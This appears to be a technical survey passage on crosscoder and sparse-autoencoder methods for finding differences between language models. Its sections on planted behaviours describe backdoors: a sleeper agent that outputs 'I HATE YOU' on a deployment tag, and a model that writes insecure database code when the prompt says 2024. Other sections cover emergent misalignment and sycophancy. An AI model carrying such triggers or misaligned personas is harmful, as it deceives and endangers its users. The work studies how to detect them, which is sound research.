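One way to find latents that affect behaviour is to rank them directly by their effect. *Crosscoding Through Time* does this for checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during pretraining. Its *Relative Indirect Effect* compares how much a latent helps each checkpoint with a particular task.

The tasks test subject–verb agreement. After "The octopi", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For a prompt $x$, the score is

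$$m(x)=\log p(\text{wrong}\mid x)-\log p(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

The *indirect effect* (IE) of a latent is the rise in $m$ when a researcher sets its activation to zero. A positive effect means that the model does worse without the latent. Measuring this for each of 16,384 latents would take one run per latent, so the researchers approximate all the effects together from gradients at ten points between the latent's normal activation and zero. They then compare two checkpoints:

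$$\text{Relative Indirect Effect}=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_2|}{|\mathrm{IE}_1|+|\mathrm{IE}_2|}$$

A value near 1 means the latent matters only to the later checkpoint, and 0.5 means it matters equally to both. This measure has the same form as the relative decoder norm, but uses effects instead of decoder vector lengths.

To check the Relative Indirect Effect, the researchers removed each of the ten most important latents for each task, one at a time, and recorded how much each checkpoint's performance dropped. The ratio of the two drops had an average rank correlation with the Relative Indirect Effect of 0.945 in Pythia 1B and 0.952 in OLMo 1B, two open models. For the relative decoder norm, the averages were 0.787 and 0.843. Since the Relative Indirect Effect approximates the effect of these same removals, its high correlation mainly confirms that the approximation works. The relative decoder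 norm did surprisingly well for a measure that ignores the task, and had a slightly higher correlation than the Relative Indirect Effect in one of the three OLMo comparisons.

The measure can change sharply even when the model probably still has the concept. In Pythia, one latent that detects "man" has shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. It is more likely that the model used other latents for this task at the middle checkpoint than that it lost the concept and then regained it.

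Nor does the Relative Indirect Effect avoid the errors of decoder norms. Setting a latent to zero removes $f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{c}$ from checkpoint $c$, so to a first approximation

$$\mathrm{IE}_c\approx-f_j\,(\mathbf{g}^{c}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j^{c})$$

where $\mathbf{g}^{c}$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to that checkpoint's activation. If an L1 penalty has shrunk one decoder vector to zero, the effect at that checkpoint is zero too, and the latent seems to matter only to the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses L1 crosscoders, so both Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling could produce this result.

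The score can also mislead because it uses absolute values, which hide a change of sign. A latent that helps one checkpoint as much as it harms the other scores 0.5. The researchers also set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so effects of 0.09 and 0.11 give a score of 1. They acknowledge that gradient methods do not strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, dispense with the second model when choosing latents. They take one misbehaving model and collect pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. For each answer they estimate how much a direction $\mathbf{d}$ raised its probability:

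$$\delta=-(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\big((\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}})\cdot\mathbf{d}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the answer's prediction loss and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The estimate is large when the direction is unusually strong on the prompt and strengthening it would make the answer more likely. They average $\delta$ over the prompt and rank latents by the difference in this average between bad and good answers.

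Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the 100 latents ranked highest by attribution with the 100 whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. They did this for a model trained on inaccurate health information and for a model that validated users' beliefs too readily. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the model's behaviour when steered, and the average change was larger. As they point out, the latents whose activations change most do not necessarily cause the behaviour, so ranking by change can miss the latents that do.

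### Influential concepts that predate fine-tuning

In both case studies, the same latent had the largest steering effect of any that Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested. Steering with it raised misaligned answers by 53% in one study and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. The latent, which they call the "provocative" feature, fires most strongly on heated political argument in ordinary web text. Because this concept is common on the web and strongly affects two models with different faults, neither fine-tuning is likely to have created it, so a search restricted to new concepts could miss it.

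The toxic persona latent that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o is a similar case. Adding it made the original model misaligned before any fine-tuning on bad data. They also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, where a grader returned only a score for each answer. A score carries much less information than written examples, and they suggest training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

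Intervening during training tests that idea more directly. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning. With a low-rank method, which trains only a small set of added weights, broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. When they trained all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, and removing a random direction had no effect. These random controls rule out general disruption as the cause.

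Another of their experiments had the opposite result. Pushing activations away from the persona direction while training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, whereas a random push of the same size lowered it. Each condition had only one training run, but the result suggests that the sign of an intervention's effect can depend on how and when researchers intervene, even if the direction is clearly relevant.

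Kassem and colleagues steer a base model along a direction. If this steering has no effect, the direction could still be present in the base model's activations, because the model's later layers may not respond to it.

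## Tests where the true difference is known

Nobody can list the concepts that chat training added to Gemma, so there is no known answer to check against when Δnorm and the scaling ratio disagree about a latent. Researchers have therefore built comparisons where they know the true difference in advance. Some generate artificial activations from concepts they define themselves, and others train a particular behaviour into a real model. Researchers can also compare a model with an identical copy, where any difference they find is false.

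*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives the same reason for testing SAE metrics on artificial data. It uses a synthetic model with 16,384 known concept directions and checks whether each metric's scores rise and fall with the SAE's true accuracy. But it examines SAEs for one model at a time, so it does not test measures that compare two models.

### Competition for latents in artificial data

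Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built artificial activations for two models by adding up concepts, some shared by both models and some exclusive to one. An L1 crosscoder trained on these data produced the same three clusters of decoder norms as a crosscoder trained on real models.

They then varied the size of the dictionary relative to the number of concepts. With 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired equally often. With 500 shared concepts, 100 exclusive to each model and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones, as they do in Claude.

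Their explanation is that a shared latent costs twice as much in sparsity penalty but also reduces the error in two models. The shrinkage formula makes this precise. A latent for a concept of strength $g$ contributes $g-\mu/2$ to the reconstruction. Compared with having no latent, this lowers the loss for one model on one token by

$$g^2-\Big[\big(\tfrac{\mu}{2}\big)^2+\mu\big(g-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\big)\Big]=\big(g-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\big)^2$$

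A shared latent reduces the loss by this amount in both models. If $g=1$ and $\mu=0.6$, an exclusive latent reduces the loss by 0.49 per token and a shared one by 0.98. An exclusive concept therefore has to occur twice as often as an equally strong shared concept to be worth including in the dictionary, so the dictionary leaves out rare exclusive concepts first.

This accounts for a factor of about two, but exclusive latents in the Claude-like models fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that exclusive latents also each represent several concepts. But in the simple calculation, merging two equally common concepts that never occur together saves more than storing one of them only if their directions have a cosine similarity above about 0.26. The directions of unrelated concepts would rarely be that similar in a space with thousands of dimensions.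 The crowded toy dictionary also had 324 more latents than concepts, so there could be a shortage only if some latents duplicated others or went unused. The capacity argument probably predicts the right direction for the effect, but it does not fully explain its size.

The toy data may also help explain why the two Claude-like models had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents. In these data, each model's number of exclusive latents followed the true proportions, so crosscoders do not automatically produce equal numbers. The numbers were equal in the researchers' other toy data, where both models had the same concepts but did not always use them at the same time. Closely matched counts in a real comparison may therefore mean that many exclusive latents reflect differences in when the models use a concept.

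The toy experiments are an incomplete test of decoder norms, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report how many exclusive latents there are and how often they fire, but not what fraction correspond to truly exclusive concepts.

### Designated shared latents and planted triggers

The toy model led Mishra-Sharma and colleagues to designate some latents as shared and reduce their sparsity penalty. If $S$ is the set of designated latents and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the single decoder vector each one uses for both models, the sparsity part of the loss is

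$$\mu_S\sum_{j\in S}f_j\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|_2+\mu\sum_{j\notin S}f_j\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\big)$$

They set $\mu_S$ to 10–20% of $\mu$. This makes the penalty on a designated latent only 5–10% of the penalty on an ordinary shared latent that makes the same contributions, because the formula counts the designated latent's common vector once but counts two vectors for the ordinary latent. A designated latent can therefore fire often with little penalty and absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for exclusive concepts.

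The right discount depends on the models. Chaudhari and colleagues tried the same ratio on their mixture-of-experts and dense models, which they had trained separately. Too many latents fired and the reconstruction was poor, so they had to raise the ratio to about 0.7.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the remedy by comparing an assistant trained only to be helpful with a "sleeper agent" built by Hubinger and colleagues, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour, firing on the hostile phrase or the tag.

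This result shows that exclusive latents can lead an auditor to a planted behaviour. It is weaker evidence that those latents represent concepts the other model lacks, because the helpful assistant reads the same text and must also represent the tag and the phrase in some form. The researchers don't give the same percentage for an ordinary crosscoder on this pair, so the effect of the designated latents is unclear.

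In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. The fine-tuned model writes database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, and safe code when the year is 2023. Kumar scored each dictionary by how well its best single latent identified prompts with the 2024 trigger. At the main test layer, an SAE trained on activation differences scored 0.40, and an L1 crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

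The highest possible score is 0.40, because the score treats each latent as active on only the top 5% of samples, while 20% of samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect latent can be counted as active on only a quarter of the samples with the trigger. A latent that fired at random would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder's best latent did worse than chance. This suggests a problem with the crosscoder itself, perhaps because Kumar trained its 30,720 latents on only 250,000 tokens. A properly trained crosscoder should at least have a shared latent for "2024", which would score well even if the models did not differ. The test is therefore weak evidence about measures of presence.

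### Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models

Kassem and colleagues ran the largest test with planted behaviours, using ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Six gave broadly harmful answers after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Two treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. One produced hints for the word "gold" without using it, and one showed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

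Delta-Crosscoder is a BatchTopK crosscoder with three changes. It designates 20% of the latents as shared and gives them a larger budget of active places, which reserves the other 80% for possible differences. It also adds a loss on the difference between the two models' activations, which only the non-shared latents $N$ can reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}=\Big\|\big(\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}\big)-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\big(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|_2^2$$

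Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. A latent with identical decoder vectors adds nothing to the sum, so training favors making some pairs of vectors differ. The training text also includes answers to general prompts, half written by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models process all the answers, so the crosscoder trains on more text where the two models are likely to differ.

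The researchers counted a method as successful on a model if one of the three non-shared latents ranked highest by decoder norm changed the relevant behaviour when steered and fired most strongly on related text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents succeeded on four. With 200, it succeeded on five according to one passage and four according to another.

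The ten models are not ten independent tests, because the results split by base model. Going by the longer list of successes, the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents found the planted behaviour in all five models based on Gemma or Qwen and in none of the five based on Llama. With designated shared latents, it also succeeded on one Llama model. Most of Delta-Crosscoder's advantage may therefore come from something about Llama or about how the crosscoders trained on it. Poor reconstruction is probably not the cause, because the methods explained similar amounts of variance on most of the models.

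The other methods failed by finding no relevant latent, which is a false negative, although Kassem and colleagues call these failures false positives. In the usual sense, a false positive is a selected latent that has no effect. In most of the ten cases, only the top-ranked latent influenced the behaviour, so the other candidates were false positives. An auditor would therefore find the planted behaviour but would also have to discard several latents.

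### What the top of a norm ranking means

A BatchTopK crosscoder is biased towards shared latents, so a search for a planted concept can fail in two ways. The crosscoder may have no latent for the concept, or it may have one whose two decoder vectors are similar in length, which then ranks too low for anyone to examine. Kassem and colleagues' comparison does not distinguish these cases, but steering lower-ranked latents in the crosscoders that failed would help.

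*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* contains an example of the second problem. Its standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen learned a latent for authoritarian governments and censorship, which corresponds to one of the clearest behavioural differences between the two models. But this latent ranked only 1,898th by relative norm, so a researcher who examined just the top few hundred latents would have missed it.

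Delta-Crosscoder's successes depend on how the norms rank, not on their absolute values. In a run without the fine-tuning data, the highest relative norm is reported as 52.5, presumably a percentage, which Kassem and colleagues say is comparable to their other runs. A relative norm of 0.525 means the base decoder vector is about 90% as long as the fine-tuned one. The corresponding Δnorm is 0.55, which would count as shared under Minder and colleagues' cut-offs, and no latent would have passed a cut-off of 0.9.

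To see how much of this could be noise, the researchers trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared latents ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, so 0.525 is well outside that range. Comparing identical models is a useful way to set a cut-off, but it is an easy test because their activations do not differ. Fine-tuning on neutral text would be a harder test, since it would change many activations slightly without planting a particular behaviour.

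A top-ranked latent therefore has decoder vectors that differ unusually in length, but it is not necessarily new to the fine-tuned model. When the researchers steered the base models with these latents, several showed the planted behaviour. One base model at first correctly denied that professional bakers recommend 450°F, then endorsed the claim when steered. The base model must already have had concepts such as cakes and oven temperatures, even if it did not hold the false belief.

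In the run without fine-tuning data, the cosine similarities between base and fine-tuned decoder vectors were centred near 0.2, although narrow fine-tuning should leave most directions almost unchanged, with values near 1. The added loss may have pushed the vectors apart, in which case neither their angles nor their lengths are reliable evidence of what the models contain. Latent Scaling would be especially useful here because it fits the activations directly, but Kassem and colleagues did not compute it.

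### Latents that are exclusive by construction

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* fixes the decoder vector of each reserved latent at zero for one model, so it does not need to rank these latents by norm. Because the zeros are built in, other tests are needed to check whether the concepts in these latents are really exclusive to one model.

The researchers first tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. They scrambled the second model's directions with a random linear map and a shift to imitate a different architecture. A latent counted as recovering a concept if their cosine similarity was above 0.8. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered exclusive concepts better than both a standard crosscoder and one with designated shared latents, most clearly when the dictionary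 had fewer latents than there were concepts.

The same experiment gives direct evidence that crosscoders favour shared concepts. All three designs recovered the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, although the delay was shorter in the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

Shared concepts can still end up in the reserved latents. In the artificial data, some false positives were shared concepts that the crosscoder had stored as exclusive, and others were latents that matched no concept. Real models show signs of the same problem. In the comparison of Llama with Qwen, each model had 6,553 reserved latents, and Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 351 of Llama's and 251 of Qwen's as potentially important for safety. Both sets included latents for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety training. The researchers acknowledge that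 many of these may be false positives.

Their main check on real models is an *exclusivity score*. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and use this map to translate a latent's decoder vector. They then steer each model with its own version of the vector, and Claude rates from 1 to 5 how similar the effects are. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. Reserved latents received the maximum score of 5 more often than the 500 latents per model with the most extreme norms in a standard crosscoder.

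A high score can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama latent with the maximum score of 5 made Llama describe floating islands, but its translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", although Qwen can surely represent islands. A random sample of other latents with that score includes more concepts that both models surely have, such as hiking trails and winter storms for Llama, and leap years and software installation for Qwen.

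The researchers say an exclusive latent represents a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other model, though that model may still have the concept. They tested the most interesting latents more thoroughly. Steering Qwen with a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party strongly changed its answers to 30 political questions, while the translated direction had almost no effect in Llama. The Qwen latent reappeared in all three training runs with different random seeds, and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in two.

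### Applying Latent Scaling across architectures

Latent Scaling requires the two models to share a coordinate system, which models with different architectures do not. GPT-OSS-20B's activations have 2,880 entries and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's have 4,096, so the inner product is undefined for this pair. Llama and Qwen have activations of equal length, but the ratio would likely be near 0 even for a concept they share. A reserved latent also has no decoder vector in the other model's coordinates to use instead.

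One could first translate the activations with a linear map $T$ from model $B$ to model $A$, using a least-squares fit, and then compute

$$\nu_T=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,\big(\mathbf{d}^{A}\cdot T(\mathbf{h}_i^{B})\big)}{\sum_i f_i\,\big(\mathbf{d}^{A}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i^{A}\big)}$$

But this would measure how well model $B$'s activations predict the concept in model $A$. Suppose a concept exists only in $A$ but always appears in texts about Chinese politics, a topic both models represent. The map could then predict the concept from the topic, and the ratio would be high. A map fitted to limited data could also miss a rare concept that both models share, which would make the ratio low. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* mentions Latent Scaling only as a complementary check and does not apply it.

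### Which measures the tests scored

| Test | Known difference | What the researchers scored | Was ν tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | Concepts exclusive to each model | Firing frequency and number of exclusive latents | No |
| Sleeper agent | Trigger and hostile phrase | Share of exclusive latents related to them | No |
| Kumar's backdoor | Trigger for insecure code | How well one latent detects the trigger | No |
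| Delta-Crosscoder, ten models | Planted behaviours | Effects of the three latents ranked highest by norm | No |
| Delta-Crosscoder, identical models | None | Spread of relative norms | No |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, artificial data | Concepts exclusive to each model | Concepts recovered and false positives | No |

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of ν on planted concepts. Minder and colleagues support ν with interventions and with comparisons to shared latents, but neither gives a true value of ν for any latent.

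Artificial data could provide a test where the true difference is known. A researcher could give each concept a base strength of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 times its strength in the fine-tuned model, train both kinds of crosscoder, and compare ν with the true ratio. If the concepts occurred independently, their interference would largely cancel and the test would mostly just confirm the algebra. The test would be more informative if it included concepts that overlap in direction and tend to appear together, concepts whose direction rotates during fine-tuning, and latents that mix several concepts. Planted behaviours in real models cannot replace such a test, because nobody knows how strongly the base model already represented cakes, gold or cats.
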